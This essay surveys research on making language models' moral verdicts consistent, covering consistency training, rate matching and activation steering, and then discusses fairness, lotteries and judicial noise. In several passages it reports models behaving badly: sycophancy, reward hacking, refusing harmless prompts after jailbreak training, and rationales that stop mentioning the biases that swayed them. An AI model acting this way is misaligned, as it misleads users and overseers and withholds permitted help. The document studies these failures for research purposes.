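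| Model | Original | Variant | Party | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything permissible | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Never gives a verdict | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Judges by topic | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Responds to Ana's reason | 90% | 85% | 20% | 0.0025 | 0 |

Only the last model has a low total. This method requires someone to decide which way each verdict should move. That is a moral judgment, but people can agree on it more easily than on a full answer key, since those who disagree about whether Ana may cancel for her sister can still agree that a party is a worse excuse. The contrast cases also have to cover many kinds of fact, or the model may learn to respond to little besides parties.

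### Learning from the answer to a clean prompt

The most widely studied method prevents uniform answers by fixing the target in advance. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced it under the name BCT. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question in a "clean" prompt, with nothing in it to sway the answer, and save the reasoning and the answer.
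2. Add a biasing remark to the question, such as the user's opinion that the answer is B. Choose the suggested answer at random.
3. Train the model to produce the saved text when it gets the biased prompt.

The loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_b)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x_b)$ is the probability that the model gives the saved text $y$ in response to the biased prompt $x_b$. The saved answers differ from question to question and don't change during training, so a model that gave every question the same answer would have a high loss. But if the clean answer was wrong, the model learns to give that answer more reliably.

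Before training, a user's suggestion made GPT-3.5 choose the suggested wrong answer 23 percentage points more often. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) reduced this effect to 3 points, compared with 16 for a control model that Chua and colleagues trained on its own answers to prompts without such suggestions. Across eight kinds of bias absent from the training, the average effect fell from 43 points to 27 with BCT and to 38 in the control.

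However, BCT did not make answers more consistent across paraphrases or option orders. With ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions, the entropy of the answers was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 after it, the same as for the control. When the model had to choose the better of two texts, swapping their order changed its choice 51% of the time before training and 49% after. Chua and colleagues point out that neither order is unbiased, so the model has no unbiased prompt to learn from. The paraphrase result suggests that developers who want answers to stay the same when a question is reworded have to train on reworded questions.

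Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied BCT to newer models and compared it with a method of their own, activation consistency training (ACT). ACT compares the model's internal states as it reads the two prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left\|h_{\theta,t,l}(x_b) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{clean}})\right\|^2$$

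Here $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the list of numbers that represents token $t$ at layer $l$, and $\theta_0$ is the model before training. The comparison covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. Gemma 3 27B resisted a user's wrong suggestion 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 86.0% and had less room to improve, reaching 89.2% with BCT and 86.7% with ACT.

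Training the model on its own answers also preserved its abilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when Irpan and colleagues trained it on saved answers from the much older GPT-3.5. When they trained it on its own answers, its accuracy was 89.1%.

Irpan and colleagues also trained models to resist jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request. On one test set, BCT cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. But on 105 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the share Gemini answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. The trained model was ignoring relevant facts, since it refused more harmless requests because they looked harmful. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding similar harmless prompts to the training data as contrast cases would fix this.

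Neither study trained or tested models on a set of moral dilemmas. Both used MMLU, which contains some exam questions about morality, but the main results pool these with questions on other subjects. Extending the method to moral cases isn't straightforward because it requires a clean prompt. A developer can easily make one from a chemistry question by deleting the user's opinion, but a story about a quarrel always comes from someone's point of view, so the developer would have to decide which version is neutral.

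### Matching rates instead of answers

BCT also works poorly when the model's verdicts are nearly evenly split. If the model answers "permissible" to the clean prompt 60% of the time, the saved answer is a single random sample, and training pushes the model toward whichever verdict was sampled.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, compare rates instead. They sample many answers to each prompt and give each answer to the biased prompt a reward:

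$$r = -(p_x - p_{\text{ref}})\,(T - p_x)$$

$T$ is 1 if the answer shows the behavior in question and 0 if it doesn't, $p_x$ is how often the behavior occurs with this prompt, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is how often it occurs with the reference prompt. Suppose the model answers "permissible" 60% of the time for Ana's original case and 40% of the time for the variant. With the original as the reference, each "permissible" answer to the variant gets a reward of 0.12, and each other answer gets −0.08. Once the variant also reaches 60%, every reward is zero. The model can still give mixed answers, as long as the mix is the same under both wordings. The method can also pull all versions of a prompt toward their average, which would suit versions that differ only in the order of their options, but Imran and colleagues' experiments always used a clean reference prompt.

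Imran and colleagues made the change mainly because of how BCT affects rationales. BCT trains the model to reproduce the whole clean answer, which never mentions the biasing remark. They found that, on questions where the remark still switched the model's choice to the suggested answer, two open models mentioned the remark much less often after BCT. Rate matching mostly preserved these mentions, except for one model on the kind of bias used in training.

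When Gemini 3.1 Pro advised buying the sweatshop supplies, it mentioned the user's own opinion, so a reader could see that the opinion might have influenced the advice. A model trained with BCT could give the same advice for the same reason without mentioning the opinion, and someone testing its rationale could then miss the influence.

Rate matching did as well as BCT on biases outside the training data for Llama 3.1 8B, and better for GPT-OSS 20B. It needed 64 questions, while BCT needed 2,048, but Imran and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each of two prompts per question, or 16,384 answers in all. The questions were again factual.

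### When the consistent answer is the wrong one

Consistency training assumes that the model's usual answer is worth repeating. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested what happens when it isn't by deliberately giving open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters one of four faults, then applying seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT.

Reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, decreased in 63% of runs. Emergent misalignment, or broad misbehavior that develops after harmful training on a narrow task, decreased in 72%. Sycophancy, measured here as confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, decreased in only 25% of 174 runs. On average, BCT raised the rate of sycophancy by 10.0 percentage points and ACT raised it by 18.8.

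Africa and Mani's explanation is that training for agreement strengthens whatever the model already does reliably. The sycophantic answers all followed one template of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. Irpan and colleagues got the opposite result because their models usually gave sound answers to clean prompts. Africa and Mani also found that sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama models without chatbot training but hardly changed in those with it, so the averages may overstate the danger for an ordinary chatbot.

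Training a model to be consistent across rewordings may not reduce moral sycophancy. In ELEPHANT, models often affirmed both sides of a conflict when given each side's story, with no other cue. The answer to a plain first-person story may therefore already be sycophantic, and training the model to repeat it across rewordings could entrench the problem. Pairing each story with the other person's account would work better, because the loss could then penalize the model for blaming whoever isn't telling the story.

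Some of the benefit in Africa and Mani's experiments may not come from consistency. Training a model on its own most likely answers, with no comparison or selection, also made reward hacking and emergent misalignment rarer and did not increase sycophancy.

### Rewarding good arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, three Google DeepMind researchers rewarded a model for arguing well, on the premise that a model that argues better will also judge better. The reward did not depend on whether the model's verdicts were consistent.

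A larger model extracted 185 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*, and wrote logical formulas for each situation and its two competing duties. Z3, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, then tested whether a person in the situation could fulfill either duty but not both. Of the 185 dilemmas, 156 passed. Ana's case would pass if she can be in only one place on Saturday, and fail if she could take the children along to Ben's. Without this check, the model being trained might earn rewards by proposing easy compromises. Z3 doesn't check whether the formulas fit the novel, and the formulas treat both duties as absolute, so they can't represent one as more important.

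The researchers paired each dilemma with five ethical theories, making 780 prompts, and trained Gemma-4 4B, a small model, as follows:

1. The model writes eight arguments about the dilemma from the point of view of the assigned theory.
2. The same model compares every pair of arguments in both orders, 56 comparisons in all. If its preference changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie.
3. A program converts the results into a strength for each argument and subtracts a penalty for length.
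4. Training makes an argument more likely if it scored above the average of the other seven and less likely if it scored below. The adjustment applies to the visible answer, not to the reasoning before it.

The table compares the untrained model, the trained model, and the untrained model with four chosen examples in its prompt.

| Measure | Before | After | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
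| Verdict changes when the options are reversed (contested MoralChoice cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable from five | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

Training more than halved the rate of changed verdicts but barely affected moral sycophancy. Accuracy on the fables fell by 3.1 points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.8).

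The improvement may partly reflect less randomness rather than less sensitivity to order. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0.7, where some verdicts change by chance. A model that gave its preferred verdict 92% of the time in either order would change 14.7% of its verdicts between two runs. At 96.6%, it would change 6.6%. Training that only made a model more decisive could therefore produce nearly the whole improvement, even if order had no effect before or after training.

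The model's style became more decisive under all five theories, with more uses of "must" and "should" and fewer of "because" and "though". The gain in consistency didn't extend to its other task, judging pairs of arguments written by people. Reversing the order of the arguments changed its preference 29.9% of the time before training and 38.5% after.

The four examples produced steadier verdicts than training did and also lowered moral sycophancy. They had an advantage, though, because they came from the same benchmarks as the test cases, while the training dilemmas came from novels. With them, the model also called 32 of 587 clear-cut cases irresolvable, up from 5, and accepted the user's framing far more often. Four randomly chosen examples cut changed verdicts to 4.3%, but the model then called 103 of the clear-cut cases irresolvable, and moral sycophancy rose to 48.8%. A low rate of changed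 verdicts is evidently easy to get, and some of it may come from constant hedging, which satisfies a consistency loss.

The framing figures are the least reliable in the table, because the small model did the scoring itself. It scored the untrained model as accepting the user's framing in 5.2% of replies, while a larger model put the rate at 54.3%. The rate rose after training under both models' scoring.

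Results from one small model show that verdicts can become steadier under reordering without becoming better, but not how often this happens. The researchers trained each version of the model only once, so their intervals leave out differences between training runs. Two further versions, one trained on artificial dilemmas and one in which the reward also shaped the reasoning, had similar rates of changed verdicts and sided with the narrator 4 to 5 points more often than the main version, which makes a fluke less likely. The obvious next experiment is to train with rewards from a stronger judge, such as the 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4. These rewards might improve judgment where the small model's own did not, because Gemma-4 changed its preferences with the order much less often and its overall preferences followed an argument's logic more than its rhetoric.

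### Training on one ethical theory

A model could also become consistent by learning one principle and applying it everywhere. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) tried this by training separate copies of Qwen3-4B on utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. They used contested scenarios from MoralChoice and had Claude Sonnet 4 identify the action each theory supports.

An answer received 3 points for choosing the action the theory favored, lost 1 for choosing the other action, and lost 3 for making no clear choice. It also received 0.3 points for each keyword associated with the theory, up to 2 points for keywords. An answer full of utilitarian vocabulary that chose the wrong action could therefore score at most 1 point, less than a correct choice with no keywords. This scoring keeps vocabulary from outweighing the verdict, but it doesn't check whether the reasoning supports the verdict.

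An and Du trained on 119 scenarios and tested on 50 others. Training raised the alignment score from 0.207 to 0.964 for utilitarianism and from 0.207 to 0.657 for deontology. It did not raise the score for virtue ethics, which started highest at 0.586.

These scores come from a softmax, like the formula for token probabilities, so they are not shares of correct verdicts. The softmax compares each theory's score with the others' and can magnify small leads. For example, at a softmax temperature of 0.1, a theory that leads two equal rivals by 10 percentage points gets a score of 0.58. An and Du also report the best score reached at any point in training, and the deontological model got worse after its peak.

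The labels also allow a shortcut. Across all 680 scenarios, the first action is the deontological choice 74.7% of the time and the utilitarian choice 58.5% of the time. That difference, about 110 scenarios, must come entirely from the 171 on which the theories disagree, so the utilitarian choice is the second action in at least 64% of those 171. An and Du drew both their training and test scenarios from this group. Unless the options also appeared in reverse order, a model could have gained a good part of its score by learning to pick the second action.

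The results show that a model can apply a trained preference to new scenarios from the same collection. An and Du did not test whether its verdicts stay the same when a scenario is paraphrased. Their method also lacks the main advantage of a consistency loss, because it needs a labeled answer for every training scenario and a decision about which theory is right.

### Correcting for framing inside the model

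Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, try to make decisions less sensitive to framing without changing the model's parameters. Their method, VALIGN, alters the model's internal state $h$ while it reads the prompt:

$$h' = h + \alpha w - \sum_{i=1}^{4}\big[(h+\alpha w)\cdot v_i\big]\,v_i$$

The direction $w$ comes from the model's internal state when it is asked which values it bases decisions on, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to push toward $w$. The four directions $v_i$ are those along which the state changes most when a description becomes more vivid or shifts between short-term and long-term consequences. The formula removes any component along them. VALIGN also adds an instruction to set aside the presentation and rely on core values.

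Hwang and colleagues tested the method on moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. Averaged over three kinds of framing, the share of changed decisions fell from 28.6% to 13.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 32.3% to 21.1% for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 21.9% to 18.2% for Mistral 7B. They report that the method also works on larger models, with several framings combined, and with more than two options.

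Telling the models to be objective, or to reason first, raised most flip rates to around 50%. Two random answers to a question with two options would differ about that often, so these prompts may have disrupted the models' decisions generally.

The strongest framing, which retold a scenario in terms that favor one value, changed 38.0% of Llama's decisions on moral dilemmas, compared with 14.3% for a plain paraphrase. But some of these retellings arguably change the facts. One turns "a post with harmful ideology" into "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a fair judge could treat the two differently. A method that suppresses these changes in decision might also suppress warranted ones, so Hwang and colleagues' flip rates need to be read alongside results on contrast cases, where the decision should change. VALIGN also requires access to the model's internal states, which companies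 that rent out models don't usually give.

### Consistency as a reward without an answer key

Many moral and philosophical questions have no agreed list of correct answers to train on. Oesterheld suggests training models to be consistent instead. People who disagree about whether insects are conscious can still agree that two phrasings of the question should get the same answer. Models can write both the questions and the paraphrases, which makes the supply of training data nearly unlimited. The hope is that a model trained this way would have to think the issues through and would become better at philosophy as well as more consistent.

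That depends on whether consistency and competence are correlated. Oesterheld tested this on a task in which models rate critiques of arguments on conceptual topics. He measured competence by how rarely a model ranked pairs of critiques in the wrong order. He measured consistency by how similarly it rated each of 398 critiques and its rewordings, using the estimator that subtracts sampling noise.

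| What varied | Number | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 32 | 0.38 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5 Nano's prompt and temperature | 116 | 0.24 | 0.0095 |
| Claude Haiku 3's prompt and temperature | 105 | 0.03 | 0.78 |

More competent models tended to be more consistent, but the relation is weak. The correlation was 0.38, which accounts for about 14% of the variation, and it drops to 0.19 when one extremely inconsistent model is included. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent. The correlation may also arise because more capable models are better at everything, in which case training for consistency need not improve anything else.

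Comparing prompts avoids that problem because the model stays the same. It resembles a crude form of training in which the developer tries many prompts and keeps the most consistent. Given the correlation of 0.24, and assuming consistency and competence both follow a bell curve, the most consistent of 116 prompts would on average be about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in competence, or better than roughly 73% of the prompts. Choosing by competence directly would gain about 2.5 standard deviations. Both measurements were noisy, which tends to weaken a correlation, so the true relation may be stronger, although the near-zero result for Haiku 3 suggests it may be weaker.

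Training a model for consistency would also optimize the measure much harder than choosing among random prompts does. A correlation found among ordinary prompts can disappear once a model has learned the easiest way to produce consistency. Dividing by the variance of the ratings, as Oesterheld does, blocks some shortcuts but not all.

Consistency is still worth rewarding because doing so discourages contradictions. If a model tells each partner in a quarrel that the other is to blame, at least one answer is wrong, and a developer can penalize the contradiction without knowing which. The reward is least useful where the model may be making the same mistake each time, and it may do harm on close calls, where it pushes the model to sound certain.

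A developer who uses it can reduce these risks in four ways:

1. Before training, read a sample of the answers that will serve as targets, and remove cases where the model's usual answer is unacceptable. Irpan and colleagues kept only jailbreak examples in which the model had refused the plain request.
2. Include contrast cases and accounts from the other person's side, in numbers large enough to affect the loss.
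3. On close calls, match the rates of each verdict, or reward the model for saying that the case is close. Don't train it on one randomly drawn verdict.
4. After training, measure moral sycophancy, responses to changed facts, and stability under kinds of rewording that the training did not include. Africa and Mani recommend repeating such checks whenever the size of the model changes, because in their exploratory runs with 70-billion-parameter models, the same methods made reward hacking more common instead of less.

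## Whether answers that vary by chance can treat people equally

Even a well-trained model will probably keep giving different verdicts on close calls, so two people with the same problem may get opposite answers. Philosophers and lawyers have long debated, in connection with lotteries, whether treating people differently by chance is unfair to any of them.

### Equal odds and unequal outcomes

The best defense of answers that vary by chance is that everyone with the same case faces the same odds. GPT-4o answered yes to one trolley prompt in 41.5% of 1,000 runs. If 1,000 different people had sent that prompt, each would have had a 41.5% chance of a yes, regardless of who they were. On this view, the system treats them equally even though they get different answers by chance.

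In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis tried this defense on a much harsher lottery. He asked why the law punishes a gunman who kills his enemy more severely than an equally determined gunman who misses. He suggested that the law in effect sentences both men to a lottery, in which the shot is the draw and the loser gets the severe penalty. In an open version of this lottery, a man who had exposed his victim to an 80% risk of death would draw from eight short straws and two long ones, and a short one would mean death.

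Lewis then wrote a dialogue between two speakers, Yes and No, about whether two equally guilty men who draw different straws get equal treatment. Yes argues that they do, because they face the same odds under the same rules and only luck separates them. No answers that the court subjects them to that luck. Yes points out that society also exposes astronauts and firefighters to extra bad luck without treating them unequally. No objects that they volunteered, and Yes replies that the criminals did too, since they knew the penalty. No calls this sophistry, because equal treatment must mean more than finding one description that fits what happens to everybody. Yes ends by noting that people already accept lotteries as equal treatment when a benefit or burden can't be divided, or can't be divided without significant loss. Lewis thought that Yes was winning but that "truth and justice are still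 somehow on the side of" No, and he left the question open.

Two of the replies that "Yes" gives don't work for a language model. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel may not know that another run would have given the opposite verdict, so they haven't volunteered for a lottery. Verdicts also aren't scarce, since telling one user that an act is permissible doesn't prevent the next user from getting the same answer.

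The philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness explains why scarcity matters so much. Broome's *Selecting people randomly* (1984) asked when fairness requires a random choice among candidates, and Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* sets out the theory Broome developed. People have a claim to a good when someone owes it to them. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so it depends only on how people are treated relative to one another. If two patients have equal claims to a single dose of medicine, giving it to neither is perfectly fair but wastes the medicine. A coin toss is second best because it gives the patients equal treatment in the procedure but not in the outcome. It is justified only if the benefit of using the medicine outweighs the remaining unfairness. In Piller's example, children who can't agree on a Sunday outing would rather stay at home than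 see a sibling win the toss, and the theory gives some support to their preference.

Piller also corrects critics who think the theory treats a chance of getting a good as a substitute for the good itself. A patient who loses the toss has received no medicine, however good the odds were. Likewise, a user who had a 41.5% chance of hearing yes but heard no has not received a partial yes.

Suppose two people post the same joke, and a platform's model removes one post and leaves the other up. The platform could have treated the posts identically, so it had no need to settle for the second-best option of giving them equal chances. A model that refused to judge anyone's case would also be perfectly fair in this sense, but useless, so the theory separately requires that claims be satisfied. Other considerations can also outweigh fairness. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, holds that a rescuer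 who can save either five people or one should save the five, even though tossing a coin is the only fair procedure.

The theory also allows weighted lotteries, which give stronger claims better odds. A model that says "permissible" more often when the reasons for saying so are stronger resembles such a lottery. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that if one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger, the second shouldn't get even a 1-in-1,000 chance. Piller agrees about very unequal claims and argues that the theory doesn't recommend a lottery for them, but he finds a lottery reasonable when the claims are nearly equal. By the same reasoning, if a model gives the wrong verdict on a clear case in 5% of runs, those verdicts are errors rather than a fair chance for the weaker side.

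### What a lottery can settle

In a Michigan divorce case, a father and the children's maternal grandparents disagreed about who would have the children on Christmas Eve and who on Christmas Day. Judge Helen Brown urged them to agree, found their arguments equally compelling, and ordered a coin toss. The state's high court censured her, though she also faced a second misconduct charge. In *Randomization in Adjudication*, Samaha (2009) considers the toss perfectly rational, since another judge might have decided on a questionable ground such as a preference for older couples over fathers. He finds one exception to courts' hostility to deciding by chance, in states where judges may divide jointly owned land into plots of roughly equal value and assign them by lot.

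In both examples, the draw creates an entitlement. Before the toss, the father had no better claim to Christmas Eve than the grandparents, and afterwards he did. A chatbot's moral verdict doesn't create a permission in this way. If the doctor may report her patient for driving despite his seizures, she was permitted to do so before anyone asked a chatbot, and an answer of "not permissible" doesn't change that. A lottery can settle who gets something, or which of two acceptable plans to follow, but it can't make a moral statement true. Someone who denies that there are moral truths can reject this argument, but would then have to object to any answer that presents its verdict as a fact.

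Duxbury (1999), in *Random Justice*, argues that lawyers underestimate lotteries. A review by the political theorist Barbara Goodwin, *Play the lottery, win a million pounds or a legal ruling* (Times Higher Education, 1999), describes a custody case of the kind he has in mind. The mother has a demanding career and a splendid house near good schools, but sometimes gets on badly with her teenage daughter. The father works part-time, lives modestly and gets on well with her. The girl is torn, and no common scale measures what each parent offers. A coin toss might make the losing parent feel that the court had trivialized the case. A full hearing would expose both parents' private lives, and the court might still give a spurious reason for its decision. Duxbury cautiously proposes that some judges might work "in the shadow" of a lottery, which would decide the case only if they failed to do so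 within a set time.

Even here the coin would decide only where the girl lives, not which parent is better for her. A model could follow Duxbury by answering that the two homes can't be ranked and that the family might reasonably toss a coin. Telling half of such families that the girl belongs with her mother and half that she belongs with her father is different, because each family would take the answer as a judgment about its own case.

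### Why wording is worse than chance

The defense also assumes that the odds are equal, but often they aren't, because a chatbot user can ask again, whereas a court tosses a coin only once. At GPT-4o's rate on the trolley prompt, someone who wants a yes and keeps asking has a 93% chance of getting one within five tries, compared with 41.5% for someone who accepts the first answer.

Samaha distinguishes three kinds of randomness. A statistically random process gives every outcome the same probability, or a chosen probability if the lottery is weighted. In an epistemically random process, an observer can't tell the outcomes apart in advance. An "orthogonally" random process follows a rule unrelated to merit, as when New York police search the bag of, say, every tenth subway passenger. Sampling at an ordinary temperature is a weighted lottery. The variation that remains at temperature 0 is closer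 to the epistemic kind, because users can't see what else the server is processing. Differences in wording create a more lasting inequality than this chance variation.

Sensitivity to wording differs from a passenger's place in line, which will probably change from one day to the next, because people tend to keep their way of writing from one question to another. It resembles the orthogonal kind only in that the choice between "AITA" and "Am I at fault" makes no moral difference. How people write depends on their schooling, their first language and how readily they defend themselves.

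Suppose a skilled writer gets a favorable verdict 60% of the time and a clumsy writer with the same cases gets one 40% of the time. After 100 questions, the skilled writer will be ahead by about 20 favorable verdicts. If both writers instead had a 50% chance on each question, either would be equally likely to end up ahead, and the gap would have a standard deviation of only about 7 verdicts.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn that outcomes may depend on "presentation skill". In their Reddit study, 37.9% of the dilemmas kept their verdicts through surface edits but not through a change in point of view, although the instructions and labels changed along with the point of view. The way an app puts the question also shifted verdicts, mostly in the narrator's favor. When a change of protocol altered whether the narrator was found at fault, it cleared the narrator in 1,715 cases and blamed the narrator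 in 395. The study used machine-written variants and did not compare writers of different backgrounds, so it does not measure how large the disadvantage is for real people who present their case less skillfully.

*The equality of lotteries* (Saunders, 2008) defends lotteries for people with equal claims, prompted by the public outcry over one that allocated school places in Brighton and Hove, England. Its argument gives a reason to prefer an artificial lottery to a "natural" one that may be biased. Whether a person's writing style happens to suit a model is a natural lottery. A company that can't remove this effect could give the model a randomly chosen paraphrase of each case, or take a vote over several, so that people with the same case face more similar odds. Paraphrasing or voting can't restore a fact that a hurried writer left out, so the model should also ask about missing facts.

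### When one answer's principle condemns the next

A coin gives no reasons, but a model does, and its reasons can conflict. Suppose two doctors describe identical patients who drive despite their seizures. The model tells the first doctor to report her patient, because one must break a confidence when nothing else will prevent serious harm. It tells the second to keep silent, because patients must always be able to trust their doctors. The argument against these answers has four steps:

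1. A principle justifies a verdict only if it supports the same verdict in every case with the same relevant features. This is Hare's universalizability.
2. The two cases have the same relevant features.
3. The first principle supports reporting in both cases, and the second supports silence in both.
4. Therefore at most one of the two verdicts is justified.

An argument can be sound even if the model gives someone else a different answer. If the first doctor examines the reasoning about serious harm and finds it convincing, she may act on it. Learning about the second answer gives her a reason to check the reasoning again, but doesn't refute it.

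The case is different when the model makes the decision itself. A person whose post a platform removes can ask why an identical post stayed up. A rule against insults, for example, can't explain the difference, because it applied equally to both posts and the outcomes differed by chance. The rule may be a good reason to remove such posts, but it doesn't justify treating the two people differently.

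According to Goodwin's review in Times Higher Education, Duxbury thinks people want "not right answers but attributable answers". A sampled rationale seems to make a verdict attributable, since the reader can trace it to a stated principle. But the principle doesn't explain the verdict if another run would have rejected it.

Samaha describes a similar problem among judges who are forbidden to toss coins. They may persuade themselves that a close case is clear, or avoid examining it closely enough to find out. They may also privately accept that the case is uncertain but present one outcome as plainly superior, which Samaha calls false advertising. Judge Brown let the family know about the coin, but a chatbot that samples one of two nearly even verdicts and defends it fluently misleads its reader as these judges do, even if the system has no intent to mislead.

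### Three replies, and what each would require

Reasonable uncertainty between moral views is a weak defense of conflicting answers. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend weighing rival theories by one's confidence in each and by how much is at stake according to each. That calculation gives the same result every time, so it doesn't support drawing a theory at random. Random drawing also makes verdicts less accurate. Suppose a person is 60% confident that preventing harm comes first and 40% confident that confidentiality does. If the 60% is accurate, always giving the favored verdict will be right 60% of the time, while drawing verdicts in those proportions will be right only $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4$, or 52%, of the time.

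A model's rate of answering yes doesn't measure moral confidence either, because it changes with the temperature, a software setting that is no evidence about ethics. If the model's developers rely on this reply, the model should give both doctors the same answer, including which verdict it favors, that the matter is uncertain, and what the main rival view implies they should do.

A second reply is that a verdict can have several sufficient reasons, such as the danger to other drivers and a legal duty to report. This is a good defense of varying rationales, but not of opposite verdicts. It would also require each answer to present its reason as one of several, because a doctor who hears only about the law might conclude that she could keep silent in a place without that law.

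The third reply is that the options can't be compared, as in the custody case, or that several are equally permissible, as in Marmor's example of the robber's sentence. It is the most promising of the three because it explains how two opposite recommendations could both be faultless. But the verdict is then that either choice is permissible, and every answer must include it. Only the recommendation may vary, and each answer must make clear that the model picked one of two acceptable options and that another user might get the other. The reply doesn't apply if the model has told one doctor that silence would be wrong.

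These requirements fit the view of Stenseke and colleagues that a model must be open about its reasons for any inconsistency. A tester can check for this openness by comparing opposite answers to the same prompt. If someone who had read only one answer would be surprised that the other existed, the answers disclose too little.

### The same mistake for everyone

Perfect consistency is also dangerous, because everyone gets the same mistake. Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but applicants have no general right that she pursue her own interests efficiently. The moral problem arises when one system replaces thousands of separate decision-makers and shuts the same person out everywhere. They cite a report that more than a third of the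 Fortune 100 companies used the same automated system to screen job candidates. The usual statistical tests of fairness don't rule this out, because a system can treat groups equally and still misjudge the same individuals every time.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a tenth of their qualified applicants. On average, a qualified person who applies to all ten gets one wrongful rejection. If the employers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject that person is one in 10 billion. If all ten use the same deterministic model, that chance is one in ten.

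The same could happen with moral verdicts. If several platforms use the same model and it misclassifies a group's humor as abuse, that group's members could have their posts removed from every platform. Uniform advice might also narrow the range of moral opinion, since readers tend to follow such advice even when they think they don't.

Creel and Hellman suggest breaking up this uniformity by building some randomness into algorithms. Sampling is a poor way to do that for a model's moral verdicts, because it changes verdicts mainly where the model is nearly undecided and does little about mistakes the model makes in most runs. If a model wrongly rejects someone in 90% of runs, ten independent runs will all reject that person 35% of the time. Intermittent mistakes are also harder to find. A single test exposes a wrong ruling that the model gives every time, and correcting it helps everyone.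 But if the model gives the wrong ruling in one run out of ten, a tester who runs the case ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing it.

To reduce the danger, decisions should involve reviewers that make different mistakes, such as other models and humans, and people should have a way to challenge a ruling. When many applicants are about equally good, an employer can also choose among them by open lottery while keeping the assessments stable.

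### Judges, noise and precedent

Human institutions accept a great deal of chance. Courts punish judges who decide cases by coin toss, but as Samaha points out, American courts assign cases to judges by lottery hundreds of thousands of times a year. Because judges differ in competence and ideology, this lottery determines the outcome of some cases.

In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein measure such differences with "noise audits", in which many professionals judge the same cases independently. In one study they describe, 208 US federal judges set sentences for 16 hypothetical cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by an average of 3.8 years. Executives at an insurance company expected two underwriters to differ by about 10% on the price of a policy, but the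 typical difference was 55%. An audit of this kind doesn't require a correct answer, because it compares the judgments only with one another.

They divide the variation into parts:

$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2$$

Level noise is variation in how harsh judges are on average. Pattern noise is variation in which cases they treat harshly, and it includes occasion noise, which is variation in one judge's verdicts over time. Comparing several models on the same cases measures level and pattern noise, while resampling one model measures occasion noise. Occasion noise is hard to measure in people, because they may remember their earlier answers, but easy to measure in a model that has no memory of earlier sessions.

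Kellogg Insight's *Is It a Coin Flip or Is It Justice* mentions a well-known 2011 study in which the same judges ruled more leniently in the morning and after lunch than just before a food break. Critics replied that the order of the cases was not random, and that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last in a session. The study is therefore weak evidence that hunger changes rulings.

If courts tolerate this much chance, it may seem unreasonable to expect more of a chatbot. But Samaha defends the lottery of judges on three grounds, and none of them carries over well:

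- Excellent judges are scarce, and litigants can't share them out equally, so a lottery gives everyone the same chance of getting one. A company can give every user the same model, unless it has to ration its best one.
- The lottery respects the mix of judges that the political process appointed. Nobody appointed the mix of verdicts that a model happens to produce.
- Random assignment creates a natural experiment that shows how judges differ. A tester can learn the same about a model by resampling it in private, without experimenting on users.

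Courts limit inconsistency partly through precedent, which requires a record of earlier decisions. A model without memory across sessions can't follow its previous ruling or explain why it is departing from it. A company can store the model's rulings and show it the most similar ones before it decides. Someone must be able to overrule bad rulings, or the model will repeat their mistakes as surely as a deterministic model would. A service that gives private advice should build its record from invented cases, so that it doesn't reuse what people told it in confidence.

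Another is appeal, which needs a human reviewer, or at least a different model, with access to the facts and the first ruling, a standard for reversing it, and the authority to do so. Asking the same model again isn't an appeal, because it only produces another sample.

Models already give plenty of written reasons, but those reasons don't bind their later answers. A court's published reasons create an expectation that the next similar case will be decided the same way, whereas a new session has no access to what the model told the previous user. A company can partly make up for this by storing the principle behind each ruling, checking new rulings against it, and sending conflicts to a person. Michigan could censure Judge Brown, but software can't be held responsible, so the company that uses a model has to answer for its rulings.

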